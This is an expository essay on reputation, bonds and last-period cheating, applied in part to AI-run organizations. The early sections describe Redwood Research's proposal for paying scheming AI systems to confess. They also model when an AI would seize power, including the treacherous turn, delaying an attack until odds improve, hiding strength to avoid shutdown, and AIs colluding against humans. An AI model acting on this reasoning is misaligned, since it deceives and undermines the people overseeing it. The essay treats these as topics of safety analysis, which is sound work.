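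*Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes one way to give an AI system a stake of its own. A schemer is an AI system that hides aims its developers would reject and behaves well only when that serves those aims. The essay suggests compensating a schemer for admitting that it is one, ending its sabotage, reporting security flaws and helping to make later models safe.

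Redwood Research argues that an early schemer is too weak to seize power and that a more capable model will soon replace it. Unless something changes, the schemer will probably achieve few of its aims, so even a modest payment could be worth more to it than continued sabotage.

The early model could instead hope that a later one will seize power and further its aims. But two models trained separately may well have different aims. The early model could try to shape its successor's aims in secret, but its own developers failed to shape the early model's aims even while working openly. The later model also does not exist yet, so it cannot promise a reward, whereas people are already there to negotiate with.

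Under the proposal, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees must use it for the model's benefit. Most of it would stay in escrow, held by a third party until both sides have met their terms. Years later, investigators would use better tools and stored records to check whether the model had kept its side of the deal. The payment works much like a bond, except that the developer puts up the money, so the model doesn't need to own anything. It also gives the model something to lose in its last days of use, when it has no future work to protect.

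If a model has V at zero and could gain 200 by defecting, with a 50% chance of being caught, the payment must be worth at least 400. If the model also thinks there is only a 50% chance of being paid, the promised payment must be 800. Redwood Research sees this lack of trust as the main obstacle. Developers sometimes deceive models in tests and may train false beliefs into them, and current law gives an AI system no way to enforce a contract. Larger promises can make up for some of the doubt, but a promise that seems too generous may look like a trick.

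Redwood Research suggests starting with small deals that pay immediately, so that developers build a record of keeping their word. It also suggests that developers agree never to lie to a model when a prompt contains a special marker that only the developer can produce. These measures would give developers a reputation with models to protect, subject to the same limits as a firm's reputation.

A copy of the model working on another task may not know about the deal, so Redwood Research would train the model on documents about it. Rewarding confessions also encourages false ones, so the proposal is to pay only models that really were scheming and were able to help. Delayed payment would give little incentive to a model that cared only about the near future. Redwood Research describes the plan as just an idea for now and calls for experiments on current models.

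It also limits the proposal mainly to systems with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. A more powerful system with unlimited ambitions might ignore anything less than a large share of that control. If it took power, it could also take back any bond it had posted.

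## The view that restraint ends when one defection buys lasting power

A premium or a bond restrains an organization only while someone is strong enough to take it away. A supplier that ships bad parts still needs buyers next year, and the buyers can still sue. An organization that gained control of a country's courts and police would have lasting power, because no one could punish it even if everyone knew how it had gained control.

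The most extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. An organization with much less power than that could still ignore its reputation, at least among the people it controlled. Companies have helped to overthrow governments, so the danger isn't unique to AI. Pessimists argue that however well reputation restrains organizations in ordinary business, it stops restraining one that has a good enough chance of gaining such power.

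### When an attempt is worth the risk

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose an organization has an opportunity to seize lasting power, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. Success is worth W to the organization and failure is worth L, while V is still the value of continuing in honest business. The organization makes the attempt if

pW + (1 − p)L > V.

The two choices are worth the same when the chance of success equals

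p* = (V − L) / (W − L),

and above this threshold the organization attacks.

If failure means closure for the firm with V at 95, L is zero. The threshold is then 10 percent if victory is worth 950, ten times as much as honest business, and 1 percent if victory is worth 9,500. Failure can also be worse than closure, which makes L negative. For example, an AI system might care about something that the authorities could destroy in response, such as other copies of itself.

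| Honest business (V) | Victory (W) | Failure (L) | Chance of success above which it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 950 | 0 | 10 percent |
| 95 | 9,500 | 0 | 1 percent |
| 95 | 950 | −95 | 18 percent |
| 95 | 9,500 | −95 | 2 percent |
| 0 | 950 | 0 | any chance at all |
| 0 | 950 | −95 | 9 percent |

An organization with V at zero expects to close anyway. This is the most severe form of the last-period problem, because it would gamble on even a tiny chance of victory unless failure brought some penalty beyond closure.

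The formula does not include q, the probability of exposure. Better records discourage ordinary cheating, but they help against an attempt to seize power only if they reveal the plot early enough for someone to stop it, which lowers p.

### How patience can encourage an attack

In repeated trade, a patient firm has more reason to be honest than an impatient one. But patience can give an organization more reason to attack when the losses would come now and the benefits later.

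Suppose honesty brings 10 a year, victory would bring 100 a year, and an attack costs 50 at once and succeeds with probability 0.2. Failure leaves the organization with nothing. If the discount factor δ is 0.5, honest business is worth 10 and victory is worth 100. An attack is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 50 = −30, so the organization refrains. If δ is about 0.905, honest business is worth 95 and victory is worth 950. An attack is then worth 0.2 × 950 − 50 = 140, so the organization attacks. Attacking becomes the better choice when δ rises above about 0.83.

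Patience has this effect only because the attack in the example is likely enough to succeed. It brings an expected 20 a year, against 10 from honesty, and a patient organization is more willing to accept an initial loss of 50 for that difference. If the chance of success were below 10 percent, the attack would bring less per year than honesty, and greater patience would strengthen the case for restraint. Without the initial loss, patience would not affect the choice, because a higher δ would raise the value of honesty and of victory in the same proportion.

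Economists have published more general versions of this result. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modeled an ongoing conflict and found that the parties waste more when they value the future more. The waste also increases with the resources they start with, how fast those resources can grow, and how effective fighting is. All of these are reasons for concern about AI-run organizations that expect rapid growth.

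In the model in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000), rivals can go to war without any misunderstanding, even when they would do better in the short run by settling. If gaining on a rival today also makes it easier to gain tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound. A party that settles shares what is available now and also gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

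*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) points to the continuing cost of deterrence as another reason patient rivals may fight. Suppose two equal rivals each receive 50 a year in peace but have to spend 10 of it on defenses. If they fight, each can expect 30 this year and has an even chance of receiving 100 a year from next year, with no need for defenses. War therefore costs each rival 10 now and brings an expected gain of 10 in every later year, so they fight if the discount factor δ is above 0.5.

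Some experimental evidence supports this view. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a model in which the parties cannot write binding contracts about everything that matters later. Their laboratory data confirmed that open conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. The political scientist Dustin Tingley likewise concluded that when one side's bargaining strength is about to change, a higher chance of continued dealings makes war more likely. These findings support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence about its size outside a laboratory, where a defeated party may lose everything.

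### Promises that a stronger party would break

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but neither has reason to trust the other to keep the agreement. Fearon argues that repeated dealings cannot solve this problem, however long the future is, because tit for tat requires the victim of a betrayal to be there for the next round, and a betrayed gunslinger may be dead.

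Promises can also fail when neither side has an immediate advantage but one is growing stronger. Suppose two organizations share a market worth 100 a year. A fight would eliminate one of them and permanently destroy a fifth of the market. This year their chances are even, so each could expect 40 a year from fighting. From next year, one of them would have a 90 percent chance of winning. It could then expect 72 a year from a fight and would accept no less in a settlement, so the other could keep at most 28, which is less than the 40 it could expect from fighting now.

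To prevent a fight this year, the rising organization can offer the declining organization the whole 100 now, but it cannot credibly promise to take less than 72 later. If δ is 0.905, the best possible settlement is worth 366 to the declining organization and an immediate fight is worth 420, so it fights. If δ were 0.5, the settlement would be worth 128 and fighting would be worth 80, so it would accept.

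In this example the declining organization attacks even though it understands its rival's motives perfectly. Fearon emphasizes that a state in this position may fear only the terms it would have to accept in peace, rather than a later attack. He cites Finland, which refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, largely because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

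Powell shows that fighting breaks out when power shifts by more than the amount that peace would save. In the market example, if both sides are very patient, the critical shift is 25 percentage points. They could still settle if the rising organization's chance of winning went from 50 percent to as much as 75 percent. Likewise, if striking first rather than second raised an organization's chance of winning by more than 25 points, no division of the market would keep both sides from attacking.

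Humans may therefore be the side with a reason to attack early. A government that expected an AI-run organization to become too strong to control might shut it down, even if the organization had always kept its agreements. An organization that expected this would have a reason to hide its strength or act first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states and finds a significant risk of war before one of them develops AI far more capable than humans.

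A rising party can sometimes reduce the danger by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI-run organization might accept a limit on its computing power for the same reason, as long as others could check that it complied.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often makes peace impossible. European leaders in July 1914 thought this advantage was extremely large, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle. He considers wars driven by fear of losing power more common, although in 1914 this fear also seems to have combined with other causes.

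### Waiting for better odds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and turns against its makers once it is strong enough to win. He called this the treacherous turn. In the threshold model, this turn can happen without any change in the system's aims. The system behaves well while p is below p* and attacks at some point after p rises above p*.

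An organization may attack long after it passes the threshold. Suppose W is 950, L is zero, δ is 0.905, and the chance of success is 12 percent this year but will be 50 percent next year. An immediate attack is worth 114, which is more than the 95 from honest business. But if the organization waits a year, it will collect 10 from honest business and then have an attack worth 475, for a combined value of about 439 today. It therefore continues to behave well this year.

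The organization would be less willing to wait if it expected to be gone by next year. If its chance of surviving the year were 20 percent, waiting would be worth about 92, and it would attack at once with a 12 percent chance of success. This assumes that victory would make it as secure as the firm in the earlier examples. Replacing AI models frequently could therefore lead to earlier attempts that are more likely to fail. A failed attempt would still do damage but would also warn people about later models.

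A long record of good conduct may tell observers very little about such an organization. Suppose they think there is a 60 percent chance that it is honest by disposition and a 40 percent chance that it is an opportunist waiting for better odds. While p is low, both types behave well. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of honesty after any period of good conduct as

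(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6.

The estimate is still 60 percent after ten years without a defection, because an opportunist would have behaved the same way below the threshold. Good conduct there is no evidence of honesty, unlike an honest delivery in the model by Kreps and his colleagues.

Few opportunists would be so consistent. If an opportunist gave itself away on 1 percent of the occasions when it could have, a hundred clean occasions would raise the estimate from 60 to 80 percent, and five hundred would raise it above 99 percent. But a more capable system might make fewer mistakes, so observers could not rely on the rate measured in an earlier system. They could also stage an opportunity to seize power and watch how the system behaved, but good behavior would be informative only if the system might have believed the opportunity was real.

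### Rivals, small steps and uncertain success

The threshold model gives an organization a single decisive chance and leaves out everyone who might resist. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for expecting AI systems to seize power depends heavily on such assumptions, typically that a system could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is less certain and the system has fewer routes to it, whether the system would try is much harder to predict.

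An organization that tried to seize power would threaten its rivals as well as its victims, so the rivals would have a strong reason to resist. In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that by the time the first AI system far beyond human ability arrived, many slightly weaker systems would already exist, and some might be guarding against it inside the company that built it. Competing companies' systems would be improving too. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much advantage the leading system would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied rivals. The rivals' resistance would lower p, and their retaliation would make failure worse for the organization.

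An organization could try to win its rivals over, but then it would have to share the gains. If five equal partners seized power worth 950, each would receive 190, and the chance of success each needed to justify defecting would rise from 10 to 50 percent. If the prize were 9,500, however, each would receive 1,900, and a 5 percent chance would be enough.

Rivals are a reliable check only if they prefer the existing order to what they could gain by overturning it. Carlsmith warns that AI systems meant to restrain one another might join forces against humans, or might each stop following human instructions without coordinating. Even rivals who want to preserve the existing order may each hope that another will take on the burden of defending it.

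Power also tends to grow in steps. If an organization needs ten successive gains and has an 80 percent chance of each, its chance of achieving all ten is about 11 percent. With a 70 percent chance of each, it is below 3 percent. Every step also gives others time to notice and respond.

Powell discusses a result by Fearon that supports the hope that gradual change will be peaceful. Two states bargain over territory that makes its holder stronger. If a small transfer of territory always has only a small effect on the odds of victory, the states never fight. Transferring a mountain pass or a river could make the odds jump, but Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large to make war certain. If war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

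But the weaker state in this model avoids war by giving in to a series of demands from the stronger one, each as large as it is willing to accept. An AI-run organization might gain lasting power in the same way, through purchases and contracts that break no promise and so don't harm its reputation for keeping its word. And if it can return to ordinary business after a failed step, it risks much less than V at each step.

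Carlsmith's analysis assumes that an AI system's estimate of its own chances is at least fairly accurate. Most organizations would then refrain from defecting because they would know their chances were poor, and a system that greatly feared failure would want even better odds. This argument is strong for any single organization but weaker if there are many organizations and some misjudge their chances.

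Suppose each of a thousand organizations has a 5 percent chance of succeeding if it attacks, but will attack only if it thinks its chance is above 10 percent. If one in fifty overestimates its chance enough to try, there will be 20 attempts, and on average one will succeed. The number of attempts therefore depends on the most overconfident organizations. If the prize is large enough to lower the threshold to 1 percent, even organizations that judge their chances correctly will try.

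### What an organization wants and what peace can offer

Pessimists often argue that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any aim. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* challenges mathematical results used to support this claim. Carlsmith argues that even if power would help with one of a system's aims, the system may have better ways to achieve what it wants overall.

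He compares a system's best plan for taking over with its best benign alternative, meaning the most attractive thing it could do without seeking power. The choice depends on how much the system values that alternative and how much more it would value having taken over. It also depends on how likely the takeover is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how strongly the system objects to what it would have to do along the way. An employee who could hack into her company's payment system makes a similar comparison. Even with a good chance of getting away with the money, she may leave it alone because she likes her job or thinks stealing is wrong.

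Some systems might gain little from getting more than they already can. If an organization could earn 10 a year honestly and had no use for more than 12, victory would be worth only 114, not 950, and the organization would try only if its chance of success were at least 83 percent. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world might let them check the paperclip more thoroughly, but it would take them away from home for a month.

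Modest wants are less reassuring if the organization doubts it will survive. An organization that earns 10 a year and has an even chance of closing each year has a V of only about 9. If lasting power raised its yearly chance of survival to 99 percent, the same 10 a year would be worth 165. It would then attack at any chance of success above 5.5 percent, even though it wanted no more income. A system may also have several aims, and Carlsmith notes that training could accidentally give it one that extends into the distant future. One such aim might make great power attractive, unless the other aims weighed strongly against seeking it.

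People can also make peace more attractive. If better pay or more freedom raised V from 95 to 285, the threshold for a prize of 950 would rise from 10 to 30 percent. This gives optimists and supporters of stakes their best reason to think they can answer the pessimists, because it uses the same incentives as ordinary business.

When the prize is very large, peace would have to offer a great deal to discourage defection. For a prize of 9,500, the same increase in V would raise the threshold only from 1 to 3 percent. The offer must also stay believable for many years, though either side may want to change the terms once it becomes stronger. If a system shares few human aims, people may not be able to offer it much that it values.

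Payments can even make an attack more likely. Suppose a payment doubles V to 190, which raises the chance of success needed to justify attacking for a prize of 950 from 10 to 20 percent. If the organization can use the money to buy computers and political influence, its chance of success might rise from 8 to 25 percent. That would put it above the threshold, so it would attack when it otherwise would have refrained. Holding the payment in escrow until much later, as in Redwood Research's proposal, reduces this danger because the recipient can't spend the money on gaining power now.

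Finally, an AI system may refuse to seize power because its values forbid what it would have to do. Let I be the loss it would attach to the necessary lies and violence, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The threshold becomes

p* = (V + I − L) / (W − L).

With V at 95, W at 950 and L at zero, an I of 855 raises the threshold to 100 percent, so the system never attacks. If the prize were 9,500, the system would attack despite the same objection whenever its chance of success exceeded 10 percent. A system with an absolute prohibition would refuse however large the prize.

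The usual answer is that a very capable system could find a way around almost any prohibition. A system that refused to lie, for example, might mislead people with statements that its own definition of lying did not cover. Carlsmith accepts that a system with many easy routes to power would probably find one that its values allowed, but a system with only a few routes might not. He considers it an open empirical question whether developers can shape a system's motives well enough to prevent the problem.

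Pessimists can accept that good values might restrain a powerful AI-run organization, since their claim is about self-interest and reputation. They would add that no one could tell from the organization's good record in its weaker years whether it had such values.

### Questions of fact that divide the three views

- How much worse do managers, sellers and contractors behave when they know that the end is near? If reputation is enough, their conduct should get only slightly worse. If restraint depends on a stake, it should hold up best where they still have a pension, a deposit or a later contract to lose.
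- Do firms with little left to lose start cheating or taking reckless risks? A firm close to insolvency may have a good name and a long record, but very little future profit.
- Do AI agents keep their agreements in repeated dealings, and does their conduct change when they know which round is the last?
- Would AI-run organizations be more patient than human-run ones? In ordinary trade patience helps to keep them honest, but it can encourage an attack that has good odds.
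- Can an organization that has cheated start again under a new name? If it can, future business is a weak stake, and a bond that it must post in advance becomes more important.
- Would customers hold one AI-run organization responsible for the misconduct of another that runs on the same model? This could give all of them more to lose, but similar systems might also find it easier to act together against everyone else.
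- Does reputation still restrain a firm that has no serious competitors, or one that expects the government to rescue it? Such firms are partly protected from punishment without having seized power.
- When companies had the means to help overthrow a government, what made some of them try, and who was still able to punish them afterwards?
- Could an AI-run organization's chance of seizing power rise past the threshold before others noticed and responded? Pessimists think this could happen suddenly, while their critics expect rivals and governments to have time to act.

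## What managers, sellers and contractors do when the end is near

If the prospect of future business keeps people honest, they should behave worse once they know that business is about to end. Economists have tested this with students playing games for money, and have looked for it among chief executives close to retirement, online sellers about to quit and mayors who cannot run again. The real-world cases are harder to interpret because people who leave a market differ from those who stay, and a failing seller may ship bad goods without meaning to cheat.

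### Known and random endings in the laboratory

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, kept the expected length of the game constant and changed only whether players knew which round was the last. The players were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who never met the same partner in more than one game. In some sessions, one kind of prisoner's dilemma lasted exactly four rounds. In others, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round and the game continued with probability 3/4, so it also lasted four rounds on average. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated, leaving out the first three games, when players did most of their learning.

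| Round | Random ending | Known ending after round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 10.6 |

When students knew which round was the last, cooperation fell by that round to about the level in one-round games. Different students played the games with known and unknown ends, but both groups cooperated at similar rates in one-round games (9 and 10 percent), so a difference in character is unlikely to explain the gap between them in repeated games. Students who knew the end also cooperated less from the first round.

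The experiment also tested something close to the restraint condition. When the chance of another round was 1/2, cheating a cooperative partner brought 35 extra points under one set of payoffs and 25 under another. Under both sets, the cheater could expect to lose 30 points in later rounds if the partner stopped cooperating for good, so honesty earned more points only under the second. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds under the first set and 19 percent under the second. The condition clearly mattered, but even when it held, at least one player cheated in about four fifths of rounds.

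Experience strengthens this pattern. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each student play between 23 and 77 games with random endings. When the payoffs could not support cooperation in equilibrium, cooperation fell to low levels as students gained experience. Players also anticipate how behavior differs between games with fixed endings and games with random ones. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people to predict their partners' moves and found the predictions generally accurate in both kinds of game.

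Some people are still tempted to defect when the ending is random. In games against computer opponents, a substantial minority of people act on a guess about when the game will stop.

### How experience brings the breakdown forward

Selten, who devised the chain store paradox, later studied how people behave when they repeatedly face a known end. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), he and Stoecker had 35 students play 25 ten-period games, changing opponents between games. In each period, each player chose a high or a low price. If both chose high, each earned 60 pfennigs, and if both chose low, each earned 10. A player who undercut a high-priced opponent earned 145, while the opponent lost 50.

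The students learned to cooperate before they learned to defect near the end of a game. In the third game, only 6 of 18 pairs managed at least four cooperative periods in a row before a final breakdown or the end of the game. In the last five games, 89 of 90 pairs did. But the students also began planning to defect earlier, on average in period 9.2 of the thirteenth game and period 7.4 of the twenty-fifth. Some of these plans are estimates, because when a player's opponent defected first, Selten and Stoecker had to infer the player's plan from notes and forecasts.

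In their account, a player who loses money by defecting too late may plan to defect one period earlier next time. A player who defected first may wonder whether waiting would have earned more. The students' plans moved against this rule in only 21 of 585 cases. The students seem to have followed backward induction one step at a time, through experience, without working it out in advance. The groups learned at very different speeds. By the last game, the average planned defection was in period 5.5 in one group and still in period 9.0 in another.

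In some later experiments, the first defection came later as players gained experience, which appeared to contradict this. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the reason by reanalyzing five earlier experiments and running a new one at New York University. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on. They make fewer stray defections early in the game, so the average first defection can come later even as the chosen round moves earlier. In the version of the new experiment most favorable to cooperation, the round in which cooperation most often broke down, excluding the first, moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

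The new experiment also shows what makes people start by cooperating. Its games lasted four or eight rounds and had an easy and a difficult version. In both versions, each player earned 12 points more in a round when both cooperated than when both defected. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 24 points more than when both defected, and the cooperator earned 17 less. In the difficult version, the defector earned 48 more and the cooperator 34 less.

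Suppose a player in the easy eight-round game thinks there is a chance p that the partner will cooperate until somebody defects, and that otherwise the partner will always defect. Measured against joint defection, cooperating on the same terms brings 8 × 12 = 96 with the first kind of partner and −17 with the second. Defecting throughout brings 24 with the first and nothing with the second. Cooperation is the better choice if

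96p − 17(1 − p) > 24p,

or p > 17/89, which is about 19 percent. The table gives this threshold for each game and the percentage of players who cooperated in games 16 to 30.

| Game | Trust needed (p) | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19 percent | 88.2 | 3.0 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41 percent | 45.2 | 3.8 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41 percent | 57.1 | 4.0 |
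| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100 percent | 19.5 | 3.2 |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any game, but cooperation in the first round varied widely. Two games had the same threshold of 41 percent, but one was twice as long, so reasoning back to its start took twice as many steps. Over the whole experiment, their rates of first-round cooperation still did not differ significantly. This is evidence against Nash's explanation that people cooperate because they cannot reason back through so many moves. If the amount of trust a game requires matters more than its length, an AI system's skill at backward induction may matter less than it first appears.

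Embrey and colleagues estimated how each player learned, then used those estimates to simulate a thousand further games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80 percent, though slowly falling. In the other three games, overall cooperation soon dropped below 10 percent. The researchers assumed that people go on learning as they did during a session of about an hour and a half, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

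Doubt about the other player's motives also affects cooperation, as Kreps and his colleagues predicted. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller (1993), people cooperated more when they had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat than when they had a 0.1 percent chance. But Selten and Stoecker point out that in the model by Kreps and his colleagues, players cooperate until near the end from their very first game, whereas real players take many games to learn to do so.

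### Chief executives before retirement

Research spending lowers a company's profit now and may not pay off for years. A chief executive who will soon retire, and whose bonus depends on this year's profit, has a reason to cut research spending. *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) found that chief executives in research-heavy industries spent less on research in their final years. The cuts were smaller when the executive owned more of the company's stock.

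Dechow and Sloan also tried to rule out ordinary decline as the cause of the research cuts. A company in trouble would probably cut other investment too, such as equipment. An executive protecting this year's profit would have little reason to cut equipment spending, because its cost is spread over several years. They found no evidence that the research cuts went together with poor performance or with cuts in such investment.

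Later work casts doubt on the finding that executives cut research and advertising before they leave. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman (1993) attributed the cuts to poor performance before executives departed. Gibbons and Murphy (1992) expected to find cuts in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in an executive's final years. Comparisons between executives can mislead, for example if those close to retirement more often run mature companies that need less research. Following the same executives over time avoids this problem, and doing so in a broad sample of S&P 1500 companies shows no cut.

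Company boards may have prevented some cuts. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that research spending is public, so an executive cannot cut it in secret. It cites Cheng (2004), who found that the directors who set an executive's pay adjust it as the executive nears retirement, to discourage such cuts. If boards did prevent some cuts, the small average effect understates the temptation to make them. Cutting research is also a mild form of opportunism, since it may break no promise.

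Studies of share awards provide clearer evidence. Executives receive much of their pay in shares and options that they cannot sell or exercise until the awards vest on a set date. Once they sell the shares, the company's later performance no longer affects that part of their wealth.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2014) measured how strongly the shares and options due to vest in the coming year tied a chief executive to the current stock price. Growth in research spending was lower by 0.11 percent of total assets when the chief executive was at the 75th percentile of this measure rather than the 25th. For a company with assets of 10 billion dollars, that is 11 million dollars. Boards had set the vesting dates several years earlier, so the company's present research opportunities are unlikely to explain both the vesting and the spending.

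An accounting rule adopted in 2004 provided another test. It would have made companies record an expense for old options that had not yet vested, but they could avoid the expense by letting the options vest early. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, Ladika and Sautner studied 723 companies that did this. Early vesting reduced their chief executives' incentives from unvested awards by 78 percent, and the study found that executives with shorter-term incentives spent less on long-term investment. Companies chose whether to speed up vesting, so selection may explain part of the result, but the rule gave them a reason to do so that was unrelated to their research plans.

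The important date for these executives is apparently when their own wealth stops depending on the company. That can be years before they leave or some time afterwards, so none of them had to be close to retirement.

### Sellers who are about to leave

Online sellers can rarely sell their reputation when they quit. eBay, for example, does not let sellers freely transfer their accounts, so a clean record is worth little to a seller who is leaving. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu reconstructed eBay sellers' histories from buyers' ratings, using the number of ratings as a proxy for sales. Sales grew by about 5 percent a week until a seller's first negative rating, then shrank by about 8 percent a week.

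Sellers' later negative ratings came about 25 percent faster than the first and did less damage, as one would expect if sellers take less care once they have less reputation to protect. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

Cabral and Hortaçsu compared each seller with that seller's own past, so permanent differences between careful and careless sellers cannot explain the final decline. Other explanations are harder to rule out. A seller who falls ill may ship orders late and then quit, and a few bad ratings may lead a seller to quit. The finding fits a last-period problem but does not show how many of these sellers meant to cheat.

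Intent is much clearer in an exit scam, where a business keeps taking money until the day it disappears. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest darknet markets (sites that sell mainly illegal goods and hide where they are run from), closed the site and took the bitcoin its users had left there. Press reports put the loss at about $12 million. The market held buyers' payments until the goods arrived, which was meant to protect buyers from dishonest sellers but also gave the operators a large sum to steal.

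An example with invented figures shows how such a market can stay honest for a time. Suppose it handles sales of 1 million dollars a week, keeps 4 percent as commission and holds two weeks of payments. The operators could steal 2 million dollars, which equals 50 weeks of commission. Ignoring interest, they make more by continuing if they expect to last longer than 50 weeks, and more by stealing if they expect the police or a rival to put them out of business sooner. Higher sales don't change the 50-week threshold, because they raise the commission and the held payments in the same proportion.

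Evolution's operators had already chosen an illegal trade, so their conduct is a poor guide to how often ordinary firms would do the same. Their case shows that a good record can make a final betrayal more profitable, since people leave more money with a market they trust. Some markets reduce the danger by giving the buyer, the seller and the market one key each and requiring two keys to release a payment, so the operators cannot take it alone.

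### Contractors and mayors

In California highway construction, the prospect of future work can shrink without anyone leaving. A main contractor bids for a state job and hires smaller firms to do parts of it. Ricard Gil and Justin Marion found in *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting* (2013) that contractors who had worked more often with the available subcontractors bid lower and were more likely to bid at all. This was not true at times and in areas where little further highway work was coming up.

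If past dealings helped only because old partners worked well together or knew each other's methods, they should have lowered bids regardless of how much work lay ahead. Gil and Marion's result suggests instead that past dealings are valuable mainly because each side expects more of them. The test is good but not conclusive, because areas with little upcoming work may differ in other ways. Firms there may be short of money, for example.

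Term limits are even closer to a clean experiment, because the law sets the last period in advance. Brazilian mayors can serve no more than two terms in a row, and the federal government has used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used these audits to compare mayors who could run again with mayors in their final term. Those who could run again misused 27 percent less public money.

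Second-term mayors have already won two elections, so they may be more skilled politicians than first-term mayors, and they have had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and controlled for political experience. The gap in corruption remained. It was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption, as one would expect if fear of prosecution partly replaces the wish for another term as a deterrent.

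The effect in Brazil is substantial but far smaller than the collapse of cooperation in laboratory games. A mayor who leaves office still has a party and a future career to consider and may be prosecuted, while a player in the last round of a laboratory game has only their self-respect to lose.

### What softens the effect

Deferred pay works like a bond, because a manager who has to wait several years for part of it can still lose that part after retiring. If all of it vests on the day of retirement, it no longer restrains the manager when the temptation is greatest.

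Deferring pay can also create new last periods. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* models a company that chooses the best possible contract, knowing that the manager can manipulate results. The contract defers pay, but the pay vests faster as the manager's term goes on. The manager's pay therefore depends more and more on short-term results, and the manager manipulates them most in the final years. The company tolerates some manipulation because the same incentives produce more effort.

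A clawback lets a company recover money it has already paid. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses when corrected accounts would have made those bonuses smaller. The rule covers the three years before the correction and includes executives who have since left. A clawback therefore has much the same effect as deferred pay, except that the company must get the money back from someone who may have spent it.

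An owner who can sell the firm's name to a successor has a reason to protect it until the sale, as in Kreps's account of the firm. eBay sellers and darknet operators have no such buyer, which may help explain why they seem to behave worse near the end than chief executives do.

Personal honesty seems to contribute less to cooperation. Three of Selten and Stoecker's 35 students always cooperated to the end unless their opponent defected first. In the experiment at New York University, nobody cooperated unconditionally, and even the most cooperative player defected at least 34 times. Embrey and colleagues cite two studies that tested whether people cooperate out of goodwill or for later gain, and both found that the motive was mainly later gain. Strangers played these games for a few dollars, so people may behave more honestly toward customers they know.

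Customers can sometimes identify the more trustworthy partners in advance. When Schneider and Weber (2013) let players choose how long to stay together, those inclined to cooperate were more likely to commit to long relationships. This also means that some of the good conduct in long business relationships comes from the kind of people who enter them.

### When an organization can foresee its own closure

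An organization often learns that it is going to close before its customers find out. As the date approaches, it has less future profit to lose, so it may take a gain it would have passed up earlier. Its customers, who expect it to last for many years, see no reason to be more careful.

If the organization can choose when to cheat, it does better to wait, because staying honest until its final sales earns it the remaining years of profit as well as the gain from cheating. Its record would look excellent until almost the last day, as Evolution's did. In the laboratory, players defect earlier because they fear that their partner will defect first, but a firm doesn't have this reason to cheat early if its customers don't know the closing date.

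People also need dozens of games to learn when to defect, and each new student starts from the beginning. An AI-run organization could start with records of thousands of earlier closures, so it might never go through a period of cooperating out of inexperience. If the dealings are valuable and each side thinks the other will probably cooperate, the New York experiment still gives some reason to expect cooperation early on, but none to expect it in the last round.

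The evidence on vesting suggests that customers should also ask when the decision-maker stops benefiting from the organization's success. For a company run by an AI model, this could be the date of the model's next upgrade, which customers could not learn from the company's closing date.

Customers can protect themselves by limiting how much a supplier can gain from any one betrayal. In an experiment by Friedman and Oprea (2012), players cooperated far more when they could respond to each other almost immediately, even though they knew when the game would end. A defector could then exploit a partner only for a moment. A customer who pays for each day's work after checking it gets similar protection, because a supplier that disappears gains at most one day's advantage. This works only for services that customers can judge quickly, so they still need a bond when faults take years to appear.

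## What firms do when they are close to insolvency

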